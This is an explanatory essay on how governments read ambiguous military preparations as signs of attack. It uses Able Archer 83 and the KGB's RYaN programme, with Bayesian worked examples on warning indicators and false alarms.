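# Worst-case readings of ambiguous military preparations, from RYaN and Able Archer 83 to AI

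## What the terms mean and what was happening in 1983

Governments watch their rivals for signs of a coming attack, but most of these signs also appear when no attack is coming. Staff work late before a war, but also before an exercise or a budget, and troops fly abroad to train as well as to fight. A government that detects part of a rival's preparations has to guess the rest, and it may guess that the rival means to strike. A much-studied case is the autumn of 1983, when NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in the command procedures for using nuclear weapons, while Soviet intelligence officers were collecting information for RYaN, the Soviet programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack.

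Imagine one of those officers, working in London for the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service. One evening in early November he walks past a ministry and counts more lit windows than usual. He knows that American aircraft have flown over 16,000 troops to Europe for the autumn manoeuvres, and colleagues tell him that NATO headquarters are sending messages in an unfamiliar format. The lit windows are hypothetical, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) reports the orders to watch for them, the airlift and the new message formats. The officer has to tell Moscow whether this is an exercise or a war, and nothing he has seen settles the question. An exercise that rehearses the move to war has to resemble it, or the staffs taking part would learn little.

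### The terms

*Ambiguous preparations* are activities that fit both an attack plan and a harmless purpose. The airlift is an example, because the same aircraft would have carried the same soldiers if NATO had been reinforcing for a real campaign.

A *worst-case reading* treats ambiguous preparations as the most dangerous thing they could be, as when an officer reports an airlift as the start of an invasion. People use the phrase both for a belief that the other side will attack and for a policy of acting as if it might, and a good deal of confusion about 1983 comes from mixing up the two. An officer can put the chance of attack at one in fifty and still advise dispersing the bombers, because dispersal only uses fuel and deprives crews of sleep, while an attack on a crowded airfield could destroy the bombers. The belief should depend only on the evidence, but the policy also depends on the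 stakes, so reassuring news can make an attack seem much less likely without changing the policy.

Both forms occur in Soviet speeches of the time. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, reportedly said in a secret speech in late 1980 that the Communist Party had warned its intelligence services not to overlook the possibility of an American missile attack. A listener could follow that instruction while thinking such an attack very unlikely. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was actively preparing for war.

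Both speeches come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. An appeals panel declassified part of it in October 2015. The Board applied much the same distinction between belief and policy to American analysts trying to read Soviet behaviour. It wanted them to weigh each possible explanation by how likely it was to be correct and, separately, by how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. It conceded that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have rated propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle as likelier explanations of Soviet alarm than real fear. But if the fear was real and the United States ignored it, a provocative exercise could have raised the risk of war, whereas wrongly assuming the Soviets were afraid would probably have done little damage.

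That is an easy case for worst-case policy because the cautious course was restraint. A Soviet planner who acted as if an attack might be coming would instead arm aircraft and shorten launch times, and those preparations would be ambiguous to the other side too.

A *preemptive attack* means striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. In August 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had the heads of the Warsaw Pact states sign a secret war-planning document that included a scenario for a Soviet strike to forestall an attempted American surprise attack. A *preventive attack* means striking now because the rival will otherwise become too strong later. The Board cited intelligence reporting that Soviet officials under Andropov had discussed a desperate strike to "level the playing field". It called this strike preemptive, as many writers of the period would have, but the strike was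 preventive because the motive the Board described was a worsening balance of power, with no enemy attack under way. The difference matters for warning because proof that no attack is imminent removes the reason for a preemptive strike but not for a preventive one.

The *security dilemma* explains how two governments that both want to be left alone can still frighten each other. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. A householder can bar his windows without alarming his neighbors, but states mostly lack that kind of option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw an offensive weapon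 aimed at them. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but thought the British overlooked how much their own fleet already threatened Germany.

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* identifies two conditions that ease the dilemma: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Jervis also argued that a state that can survive a surprise attack need not act at the first ambiguous sign of menace and can wait for another. He added that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Ronald Reagan came to suspect something like this about his opponents. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show him reflecting, as he weighed the intelligence on the war scare, that maybe the Soviets "are scared of us & think we are a threat".

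*Half-hidden preparations* are those whose existence a rival detects but whose purpose, scale or stage it cannot establish. Ambiguous preparations need not be half-hidden, since an exercise announced months ahead and open to observers can still fit an attack plan. A US-led naval exercise of August and September 1981 was half-hidden. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, recounts how 83 allied ships led by the carrier *Eisenhower* passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain under radio silence, jamming radars and sending false radar signals. They evaded a Soviet satellite launched to find them. Soviet reconnaissance aircraft eventually identified the ships, but at first could not track them. Four ships then left the main force, sailed round the north of Norway and stayed for nine days near the militarily important Kola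 Peninsula in the Soviet Union.

### From détente to the autumn of 1983

The tension of 1983 had begun to build before Reagan took office. Détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations in the 1970s, was already in trouble when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979. Under President Jimmy Carter, the United States had announced plans for a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and a stealth bomber. According to the Board, Soviet analysts saw these as the beginnings of a first-strike force because they seemed able to destroy missiles in their silos. NATO, meanwhile, decided to place about 600 Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in western Europe. Its governments called this a response to the SS-20, a Soviet missile aimed at them, but Soviet leaders seem to have seen it as another step towards a first-strike force. Reagan accelerated the build-up from January 1981.

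In February 1981 the United States also began sending aircraft, and later ships, towards Soviet borders. Bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on, or a squadron headed straight for Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute. The flights were irregular, sometimes several in a week and then none for a while. Fischer wrote that the purpose was less to signal American intentions than to keep the Soviets guessing, which would make these operations a case of deliberate ambiguity. His evidence is thinner here than for the rest of the chronology, and consists largely of published accounts and officials' later recollections. One former defence official, Fred Iklé, said that nobody had written anything down.

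Brezhnev died on 10 November 1982 and Andropov succeeded him, so the man who had told the KGB that Washington was preparing for war now led the country. On 8 March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 23 March he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for ground- and space-based defences against ballistic missiles. Andropov replied within days that a layman might find the plan attractive because the president spoke of defensive measures, but that the United States was still improving its offensive forces and seeking the ability to strike first. This is a clear case of the security dilemma. A missile defence can look threatening because a country that can stop retaliation has less reason to refrain from attacking. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, saw another problem. He told an American journalist that month that his country could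 not equal the quality of US arms "for a generation or two".

In April and May the US Pacific Fleet held its largest exercises yet in the north-west Pacific, with forty ships, and came within 450 miles of the Kamchatka Peninsula. Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a small Soviet-held island in the Kurils. The Soviet government protested that American planes had flown 20 miles into its airspace and stayed for up to 20 minutes. According to Fischer, Soviet commanders then put their air defences in the region on alert for the rest of the spring and summer, and their superiors reprimanded, transferred or dismissed some senior officers.

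Korean Air Lines Flight 007 flew into that region on 1 September, far off course. Soviet air defence units tracked the Boeing 747 for more than an hour, over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin, before an interceptor fired two missiles and killed all 269 people aboard. American RC-135 spy planes routinely flew a similar path. Fischer judged that the local commander had made a serious but honest mistake. He also noted a Soviet journalist's later claim that a new law had authorised commanders to destroy any intruder, which would make the shooting more deliberate.

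Each side then adopted a worst-case reading. US officials denounced the shootdown as deliberate mass murder and never officially withdrew the charge, although the CIA and the National Security Agency had concluded by the following day that the Soviets probably did not know they were firing at an airliner. In Moscow, the Defence Ministry and the KGB told the Politburo in a classified memorandum that American special services had organised the flight as a provocation. The memorandum is hard to dismiss as mere propaganda because it was secret, though the ministry and the KGB had every reason to cover for their own services. On 29 September Andropov said publicly that recent events had "completely" dispelled any illusion that the Reagan administration might change for the better.

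By then Andropov was gravely ill. His kidneys failed in late September, and he missed the Kremlin celebrations of 7 November. In October US forces invaded Grenada, a small Caribbean state with a Marxist government, and Soviet spokesmen called it a "bandit attack". The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany late in the year, after Able Archer had ended, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. Andropov died on 9 February 1984.

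All this had soured relations but had not yet produced a crisis. Fischer pointed out that the two superpowers were not facing each other anywhere in 1983 in a confrontation likely to grow into full-scale nuclear war. There was no equivalent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Soviet officers reading the signs that autumn had no obvious dispute to connect them to.

### Why minutes mattered

Soviet planners had long expected a nuclear war to grow out of a political crisis and then a conventional war, which would give them days to prepare. A surprise attack would leave them much less time. The Board estimated that in the 1970s Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States and between 5 and 15 minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines. New radars in 1981 and fuller satellite coverage in 1983 raised the warning to about 30 minutes for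 missiles from the United States and a little over 15 for those from submarines. The Soviets estimated that the Pershing II would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about 8 minutes.

The Soviet figures do not quite agree. A KGB cable of February 1983, which Fischer reproduced, allowed roughly 20 minutes to react to missiles from the United States and put the Pershing's flight time at four to six minutes. The Board gave the Pershing's range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites, while Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. In Jervis's terms, Soviet leaders felt more vulnerable than they were, at least as far as Moscow was concerned. But other command bunkers and missile silos in the western Soviet Union were closer to the launchers.

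The Board thought that in most circumstances Soviet leaders would have had at most ten minutes after confirming an attack to confer, agree and send orders, probably while on their way to a bunker. No more than three politicians could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and when time was shortest the General Secretary could do it alone. In the autumn of 1983 the General Secretary had kidney failure. If no order came, the missiles would stay in their silos. They were the only large force that could launch quickly, since the bombers needed hours or days to prepare and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were normally at sea.

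Short flight times therefore made ambiguous signs matter more. An intelligence service that had days to decide could watch the lit windows for another night. But when only eight minutes separated launch from impact, waiting for proof meant waiting until the missiles were in the air. Soviet officials therefore wanted warning from the period of preparation, when signs of war look most like signs of an exercise.

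### The claim to be tested

One might conclude from this that half-hidden preparations are more dangerous than fully hidden or fully visible ones. A rival that detects preparations but cannot establish their purpose, scale and stage has to guess. On this view, it is more likely to assume the worst and act on it than a rival that detects nothing or one that can establish all three.

"More dangerous" here means more likely to cause a war that neither side planned. Whether a side gains a military advantage by concealing its preparations is a separate question. The claim is that a partial view is more dangerous than either complete secrecy or openness, and it could be wrong about either comparison.

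## How an attack is inferred from preparations, and how the inference fails

In the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin made war look possible, American intelligence officers began to write down a method for spotting preparations for an attack. Analysts imagine which units a rival would move before attacking, what it would stockpile and whose leave it would cancel. They list the traces these steps would leave and give the list to people who might see those traces. They then weigh the reports that come back and decide whether to warn anyone. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo, who had worked on warning for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, traced the first lists to small, informal efforts during the crisis.

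An *indicator* is an observable event that analysts expect to be more common before an attack than at other times. In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an insider's account of the American system from the early missile age, Patton used the word more strictly, to mean a major action that the Soviets had to take before they were ready to fight. He called evidence that they were taking it an "indication", and thought people kept forgetting the difference. Staff at the US embassy in Moscow might notice on the way to work that some underground stations had closed and that fire engines were missing from their usual places. Inferring a coming attack from this evidence could fail in two ways. The cause might be engineering works and a large fire rather than last-minute civil defence measures. Even if the civil defence measures were real, the Soviets might have taken them because they feared an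 attack themselves.

One such list, the U.S. Air Force's *Indications List* from the early 1950s, has 373 numbered signs. Most are signs of Soviet preparation for general war, and the rest are signs of an atomic air attack on the United States. The first is an unusual increase in budgets. Later entries include cancelled leave, mass immunisation of people and animals, the removal of street signs, and "Reports of unconventional flying objects". Entries near the end include heavily guarded packing crates of a stated size, bombers parked over loading pits, and large shipments of burn ointment.

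The order of the entries roughly follows a trade-off, common to all such lists, between how early a sign appears and how clearly it points to an attack. Patton sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range preparations such as building up a military capability to actions that accompany the attack itself. The early signs leave time to respond but are ambiguous, since a state may increase its budget for many reasons. A bomber over a pit with its bomb-bay doors removed has few harmless explanations, but anyone who sees one may have only hours to respond.

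### The arithmetic of one sign and of three

The following numbers illustrate how much one sign should change an analyst's mind. They are invented, because the superpowers never attacked each other and nobody can measure the real frequencies. Suppose that in any given week the chance that an attack is coming is 1 in 1,000, and that ministry windows stay lit late in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 10 per cent of other weeks. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not, is then 90 divided by 10, or 9.

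Over 10,000 weeks, an attack would be coming in 10, and the windows would be lit in 9 of those. The windows would also be lit in 999 of the 9,990 ordinary weeks. An officer who sees lit windows is therefore in one of 1,008 weeks, of which 9 precede an attack, so the probability of an attack is about 0.9 per cent. Lit windows raise that probability nearly ninefold, but it remains low because attacks are so rare that almost all lit windows occur in ordinary weeks.

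Now suppose the officer also learns of an airlift and of unfamiliar message formats, and that each has the same likelihood ratio of 9. If the three signs are independent, meaning that in an ordinary week one makes the others no more likely, he can multiply the ratios. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

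The odds of attack start at 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 9 three times gives 729 to 999, a probability of about 42 per cent, which is high enough that a reasonable person would wake the head of government.

But an exercise keeps officials at work late, fills the airfields and changes the message formats all at once. If the 10 per cent of ordinary weeks with lit windows are the weeks with exercises, the airlift and the new formats appear in those same weeks. All three signs together are then only 9 times more common before an attack, the same as one sign alone, and the probability stays near 0.9 per cent. The officer who multiplies the three ratios as if the signs were independent overstates the probability nearly fifty-fold, even if every observation is accurate.

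Real signs fall somewhere between these extremes. But once an analyst knows that an exercise is under way, the signs that any exercise produces should barely change his estimate of the risk of attack. He learns more by looking for things that an attack needs and an exercise does not, such as burn ointment, than by looking for lit windows.

Long lists make this mistake easy. The Air Force list combined many older lists and kept some duplicates, so Soviet submarines in unfamiliar waters appear as both number 120 and number 143. Joint manoeuvres, training with satellite forces, training with other services and amphibious training all have their own numbers, some of them more than one. A single large landing exercise with allied troops could therefore satisfy at least five entries, and a clerk who counted ticks would see a surge in warning signs.

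Reports that arrive by apparently separate routes can also turn out to have the same origin, as when three embassies pass on one rumour. Grabo called this "false confirmation" and regarded it as a constant hazard in a crisis, when newspapers, foreign governments, cranks and the enemy's own disinformation officers all contribute reports.

### Other ways to go wrong

None of the 373 entries in the Air Force list describes something that would make war less likely, such as a government sending reservists home. Entry 204 is the withdrawal of satellite countries' merchant ships from international routes, and entry 205 is an unusual number of communist-bloc merchant ships in any foreign port. Either might precede a war, but entry 206 is any variation in the ships' routes or activities, so almost any change in what they do counts as a warning. Western lists were much alike in this respect. *Indications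 of Russian Preparations for War*, a top-secret annex whose spelling suggests it is British, lists landing craft, faster refits at shipyards, underground factories and the dispersal of industry. The KGB's 1984 catalogue, reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984), covers similar subjects from the Soviet side, with sections on political and military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

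The omission matters because an absent sign is also evidence. In the example above, dark windows are nine times more common in ordinary weeks than before an attack. Suppose an officer checks six independent indicators, each as informative as the windows, and finds only three. The three absences exactly cancel the three findings, and the probability of an attack returns to 1 in 1,000. If his reporting form has room only for what he found, headquarters will calculate a probability of 42 per cent. Patton's colleagues partly guarded against this by preparing summaries of "negative and positive" indications, but their lists for collectors still included only alarming signs.

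An officer may also report something alarming because headquarters has ordered him to, while privately thinking it means nothing. Former KGB officers later described this happening under RYaN. Their superiors could easily mistake such a report for the officer's own judgement. If he would have sent the same report in any week with lit windows, it is no more evidence of an attack than the lit windows are. Patton saw a milder version of this danger in his own service. He wanted watchers to work on the assumption that the Soviets were looking for a good moment to attack, and to treat every exercise as a deployment or a possible rehearsal. But he feared that drilling this into the whole intelligence workforce would produce "unduly alarmist" reporting, so he preferred to give the job to a small group of enthusiasts and have a joint committee check their conclusions.

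Expectations cause some of the errors before anyone writes a report. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident of their theory. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with reversed colours than normal cards, and at first often mistook them for normal ones.

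Jervis did not think this was simply irrational. Someone with good reason to believe a state is aggressive should be suspicious of its moves, and a scientist who dropped a theory whenever a reading didn't fit it would make no progress. He pointed out that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each Nazi action into his existing view much as Neville Chamberlain did. Jervis's later book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* called the defensible form of this habit "rational cognitive consistency", according to a review on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

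Bayes' theorem helps to show how far an analyst's prior suspicion can defensibly shape his conclusion. Suppose lit windows are nine times as likely when an attack is coming as when it is not. An analyst who sees them after starting with a 1 in 10 estimate of attack should raise it to 50 per cent, while a colleague who started at 1 in 1,000 should raise his to 0.9 per cent. Both have read the evidence correctly, and they differ only because their starting estimates did. But the first analyst would be counting his suspicion twice if he decided that the windows were especially sinister because an attack was likely, and then cited them as proof that an attack was likely. A KGB officer who took Andropov's speech of May 1981 at its word would have been prone to this error.

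The opposite failure is to have the right evidence and not notice it. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied why the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the United States, and RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) sums up her theory as a failure to see the signals amid the noise. Signals are clues that point to the coming attack, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading material around them. It was easy to tell them apart after the attack, but beforehand the clues pointing to Hawaii were mixed in with clues pointing to other targets.

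In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) reworked the Pearl Harbor case with a Bayesian model and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. Navy analysts who had lost track of the carriers' radio traffic supposed that the carriers were in home waters. That was a fair guess, since ships in port are quiet, but a fleet on its way to a surprise attack would be quiet too. In their model, a threat moves through stages, and each new signal, or lack of one, changes the probability that the threat is at each stage. The model also allows for unreliable sources and for signals that depend on each other. They conceded that real use would probably need software.

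Finally, analysts may forget that their rival does not know what they know. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes a US intelligence report of May 1984 that explained Soviet alarm as propaganda meant to discredit American policy. US analysts knew that NATO had no plan to attack, so fear of an attack seemed an unlikely motive, but Soviet analysts did not know this. Analysts sometimes also know too little about their own side. Grabo warned that a sudden enemy alert may be a defensive response to something one's own forces have just done, and that an intelligence service may report the response as a threat if its government has not told it about the move.

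### Why suspicion can be right

All this might suggest that governments should relax about exercises. Three surprise attacks show why they have trouble doing so.

By June 1941 Germany had moved about three million soldiers to the Soviet frontier. Soviet border units and spies reported the build-up, and German reconnaissance aircraft repeatedly crossed into Soviet airspace. Churchill sent a warning in April, and Richard Sorge, a Soviet agent in Tokyo, sent several. German officials spread the story that the troops were in the east to train for the invasion of Britain, out of reach of British bombers. Joseph Stalin suspected that the British were trying to drag him into their war, and he expected Hitler to make demands before attacking. Some of the invasion dates his agents had reported had already passed. On 14 June the Soviet news agency, TASS, published a denial of the rumours of war. Germany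 launched the invasion, Operation Barbarossa, eight days later and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. Fischer concluded that memories of the attack influenced RYaN and how Moscow perceived threats in the early 1980s.

In Czechoslovakia in 1968 the exercises took place in full view. Soviet troops entered the country in June for a staff exercise and were slow to leave. In late July the Soviet army began a large supply exercise near the borders, calling up reservists and taking over civilian lorries. Meanwhile Soviet leaders openly pressed the government in Prague to reverse its reforms. In early August the two leaderships met and announced an understanding, and many Western observers decided that the danger had passed. Soviet and allied troops invaded on the night of 20 August.

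Western governments had seen the forces gather but dismissed, or at least discounted, the likelihood that Moscow would use them. Patton had written years earlier that in a local crisis the build-up may be as complete as it will ever be before political leaders decide to attack, and that watching the troops cannot reveal a decision they have not made. The warning in 1968 is therefore hard to classify as a success or a failure. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings in general fall on a spectrum between the two. Grabo wrote that no amount of warning would have changed the military outcome for the Czechoslovaks.

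Egypt used an exercise as cover in 1973. On 1 October its army began large manoeuvres along the Suez Canal, as it had in earlier years. Israeli intelligence saw troops and bridging equipment move up to the water and attributed them to the exercise. Its chiefs also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israeli airfields. A lieutenant in the southern command, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be hiding preparations for war, but his superior did not pass the paper on. On the night of 4 October the families of Soviet advisers began to fly out of Egypt and Syria. An exercise could explain the bridging equipment but not the families' departure. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. American analysts had also been "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong", according to their own post-mortem, which Batchelder quotes in *Combating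 Surprise*.

Grabo listed calling a deployment an exercise among the simplest ruses in warfare, along with offering to negotiate on the eve of an attack. She noted that such ruses keep working on people who know about them. If attackers tend to disguise deployments as exercises, learning that troops are on an exercise is no reason to think an attack less likely than it was to begin with.

A watcher needs to know how often an exercise comes with an attack. These cases show only how often an attack came with an exercise or some other cover story, so they do not show that exercises usually conceal attacks. To work that out, the watcher would also have to count the exercises that ended without an attack, and few books cover those. NATO held large manoeuvres in Europe autumn after autumn without attacking. A Soviet general who reasoned from 1941 alone would have had a vivid example of the harm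 a missed warning can do, but would not have known how common false alarms would be.

### The price of missing fewer attacks

A *missed warning* is a failure to infer an attack that is coming, and a *false alarm* is the inference of one that is not. A government can always have fewer of the first by accepting more of the second. Take the three independent signs from the earlier example, and suppose that the watchers must choose in advance how many they need to see before they sound the alarm:

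| Alarm if the watchers see | Attacks missed | False alarms in 1,000 ordinary weeks |
|---|---|---|
| at least one sign | 0.1% | 271 |
| at least two signs | 2.8% | 28 |
| all three signs | 27.1% | 1 |

A thousand weeks is about nineteen years, so the most cautious rule in the table would give about fourteen false alarms a year while missing almost no attacks. The strictest would give about one false alarm in two decades of peace but would miss more than a quarter of attacks. The rows differ only in how readily the watchers act on the same evidence. If one exercise causes all three signs, they appear together or not at all, and the choice of rule makes no difference. Every rule then misses 10 per cent of attacks and gives 100 false alarms in a thousand weeks.

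Better evidence is the only way to reduce both errors at once. The CIA's *Indications and Warning* records that in 1977 the Pentagon's intelligence agency began sponsoring a project to choose targets for collection that would give "unambiguous and timely warning" of Warsaw Pact preparations. The CIA's *Warning of War in Europe*, however, predicted that warnings would reach policymakers in increments, through an ambiguous process of constant reassessment.

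The right row of the table depends on what the alarm sets off. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an alert does a fixed amount of harm, such as lost training, whether or not an attack follows, and a missed attack does much more. Leaving aside the option of waiting for more evidence, an alert is justified when the probability of attack exceeds the harm from an alert divided by the harm from a missed attack. If a missed attack would be a thousand times worse than an alert, any probability above 0.1 per cent justifies an alert, and lit windows alone would be enough. Grabo reasoned in the same way about Pearl Harbor. She thought that a judgement in early December 1941 of even a 10 per cent chance of attack there would probably have led the Navy to disperse its fleet. The calculation is very different for a first strike, because a strike on a false alarm starts the war it was meant to pre-empt.

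Grabo argued that an intelligence service that always reported the worst case would soon lose all credibility. She knew people who thought reporting the worst case was the whole purpose of warning intelligence, and she called the idea "totally erroneous". Her view is compatible with Patton's rule that watchers should assume hostile intent, as long as the assumption guides what they look for and does not influence what they conclude. Patton said that intelligence officers "need not be ruled by" it.

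An intelligence service can lose credibility even if it makes no mistakes. In the first winter of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly ordered an attack in the west and then postponed it, often at the last minute. A deputy to the head of German military intelligence was passing warnings to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. Grabo noted that these were valid when issued, but in The Hague they looked like repeated false alarms. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces. Israel had a similar experience in 1973, when it mobilised at some expense in May for an attack that did not come.

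A government that responds to every warning runs into the security dilemma. Grabo pointed out that a large mobilisation may deter an undecided enemy, but may also provoke him into a preemptive strike. She thought that where the danger was nuclear war, the fear of provoking it could outweigh the fear of a surprise attack.

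## RYaN, the Soviet programme to detect a nuclear attack in preparation

RYaN began as a computing project in 1979, when the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate asked its research institute for new methods of early warning. The institute began a study, planned to last several years, of whether computers could help to analyse intelligence. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues from East German files that the project had its roots in the Carter years and was not a reaction to Ronald Reagan. People have since used the name RYaN for a computer model, a list of warning signs and a set of orders to spies. These had reached different stages by November 1983, and much of the argument over whether RYaN worked comes from treating them as one thing.

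### From research project to standing order

After Andropov told the KGB in May 1981 that Washington was preparing for war, the study became urgent. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, he gave a special institute until November to define the task and draft orders for the residencies, the KGB's stations abroad. The institute asked for more time but did not get it. Some officers abroad thought the rush had produced badly conceived orders. The KGB had always reported on American political intentions, but nobody had asked it for this kind of military intelligence before.

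Andropov's private view was milder than his speech. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German documents with commentaries, quotes him telling the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that year that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. So Andropov, who launched the programme, may have adopted the worst-case reading more as a policy than because he believed it.

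Headquarters sent formal instructions to its residencies in the United States in 1982, and a shorter version to western Europe within a month. On 17 February 1983 it sent London a "permanent operational assignment" to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear missile attack, with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where British leaders would shelter, check how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people who would decide to use nuclear weapons, as well as the heads of churches and banks. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Headquarters believed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. A telegram in March warned that the Americans might disguise their preparations as manoeuvres.

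The text of the February order comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British and defected in 1985. When he published it in 1991, he reproduced only the first page in facsimile and gave the rest in English translation. Colom Piella, who doubts much else in Gordievsky's story, still accepts the telegrams of early 1983 as genuine. A Stasi record of October 1983 confirms the two-week reporting rule.

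The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, agreed to help in January 1983. It had a large eavesdropping service, many agents in West Germany and a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp. In August 1984 East Germany's foreign intelligence service, headed by Markus Wolf, hosted Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, for five days of talks about the programme in East Berlin. Wolf (1984) recorded in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* that the KGB had set up a RYaN division only the month before. The KGB had earmarked 300 posts for the programme, including 50 in the new division, which planned to keep two officers on duty around the clock. In February 1985 Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, made detecting a surprise attack an absolute priority for the whole ministry.

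By 1986 the East Germans estimated that they could cover 226 of 292 indicators, "to varying degree". It is uncertain when the list was completed. Historians often give 1986, but the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* dates the KGB catalogue to 26 November 1984, and Shapkin had told his hosts in the summer of 1984 that the indicators would need constant revision.

RYaN continued after the tension that had produced it eased. KGB summaries survive for many of the months between August 1986 and April 1989. By the end of that period, the watchers were reporting on the removal of the missiles that had alarmed them. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, said the programme had been reduced to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. He shut it down in November 1991.

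### What the watchers looked for

The political indicators covered the whereabouts, working hours and habits of senior officials. Many concerned particular places in Washington, including the White House parking lot, and officers were also to track the most important documents in the US National Archives. Military indicators included large exercises, airlifts, changes in communications and the issue of protective suits. One indicator for Western intelligence services was a build-up of staff at embassies. Civil defence indicators covered blood drives, vaccination campaigns, new shelters and stocks of food. Economic indicators included transfers of money to banks in neutral countries and the mass slaughter of cattle. The Board adds that officers were to monitor the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

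A full parking lot at the White House is as weak a sign of a coming nuclear attack as lit ministry windows. The invasion of Grenada in October 1983 must have kept many officials at their desks, and an exercise involving them would also fill the lot.

A blood drive is somewhat better evidence of preparations for an attack, because staff rehearsing a war on paper don't need blood. But hospitals need blood all year round, so a watcher would have to know the normal level of stocks and see them rise sharply above it. He couldn't learn either from a single appeal for donors.

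Suppose instead that archivists moved the Declaration of Independence to a shelter. They might be repairing the building, but an exercise would seldom require them to move the real document, so this sign would distinguish an attack from an exercise better than the other two. A watcher would learn much less from seeing the Declaration stay in its case, because a government that wanted surprise could leave it there.

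The slaughter of cattle would be a useful sign if NATO governments did it before an attack, since no NATO exercise called for it and the usual harmless causes, such as drought or expensive feed, are easy to check. But Fischer, in his commentary on the Stasi files, thinks the KGB took signs like this from the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war. If NATO governments would not have done the same, the sign's likelihood ratio would be about 1, and seeing it should not have changed a watcher's estimate of the chance of an attack.

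Shapkin pointed out in Berlin that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces stood permanently at high readiness, so a government could launch a surprise attack without taking many of the steps on the list. He wanted to keep only the indicators that were indispensable for an attack, which is close to Patton's strict definition. The KGB wanted documents showing that NATO had decided to attack, and Shapkin regarded the whole list as a fallback for cases where it could not get them. Neither the KGB nor the Stasi had an agent close enough to an American president to supply such documents.

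Even a good sign was useful only if the report arrived in time. Agents had passed on information at secret meetings or left it at agreed hiding places, which was safe but slow. Nine months after Able Archer, Shapkin brought Wolf a new device for encrypted communication with selected agents.

Jones, another commentator, partly defends the list. He thinks the full version makes the programme look more rational than the short one Gordievsky published does. For example, RYaN's watchers eventually identified the two planes from which an American president would have run a nuclear war. An unexpected takeoff by those planes would have been a more telling sign than activity in a parking lot.

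### The computer model

Most of what outsiders know about the computer model comes from the Board's 1990 report. According to the report, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to track the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and told the Politburo that it could no longer judge the balance without such a model. Military and economic specialists assembled about 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the factors the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 people fed in new figures, including secret ones from the state planners on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

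The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Enough to be safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's calculated position by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which it would be dangerously inferior |

The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo once a month. Because the score was a ratio, it could fall while the Soviet economy grew, if the American economy grew faster. By 1984 the score was already well below the level that the model's experts considered safe, yet the United States had not attacked. An analyst could have taken this as a reason to doubt the model, or concluded that the danger was still to come.

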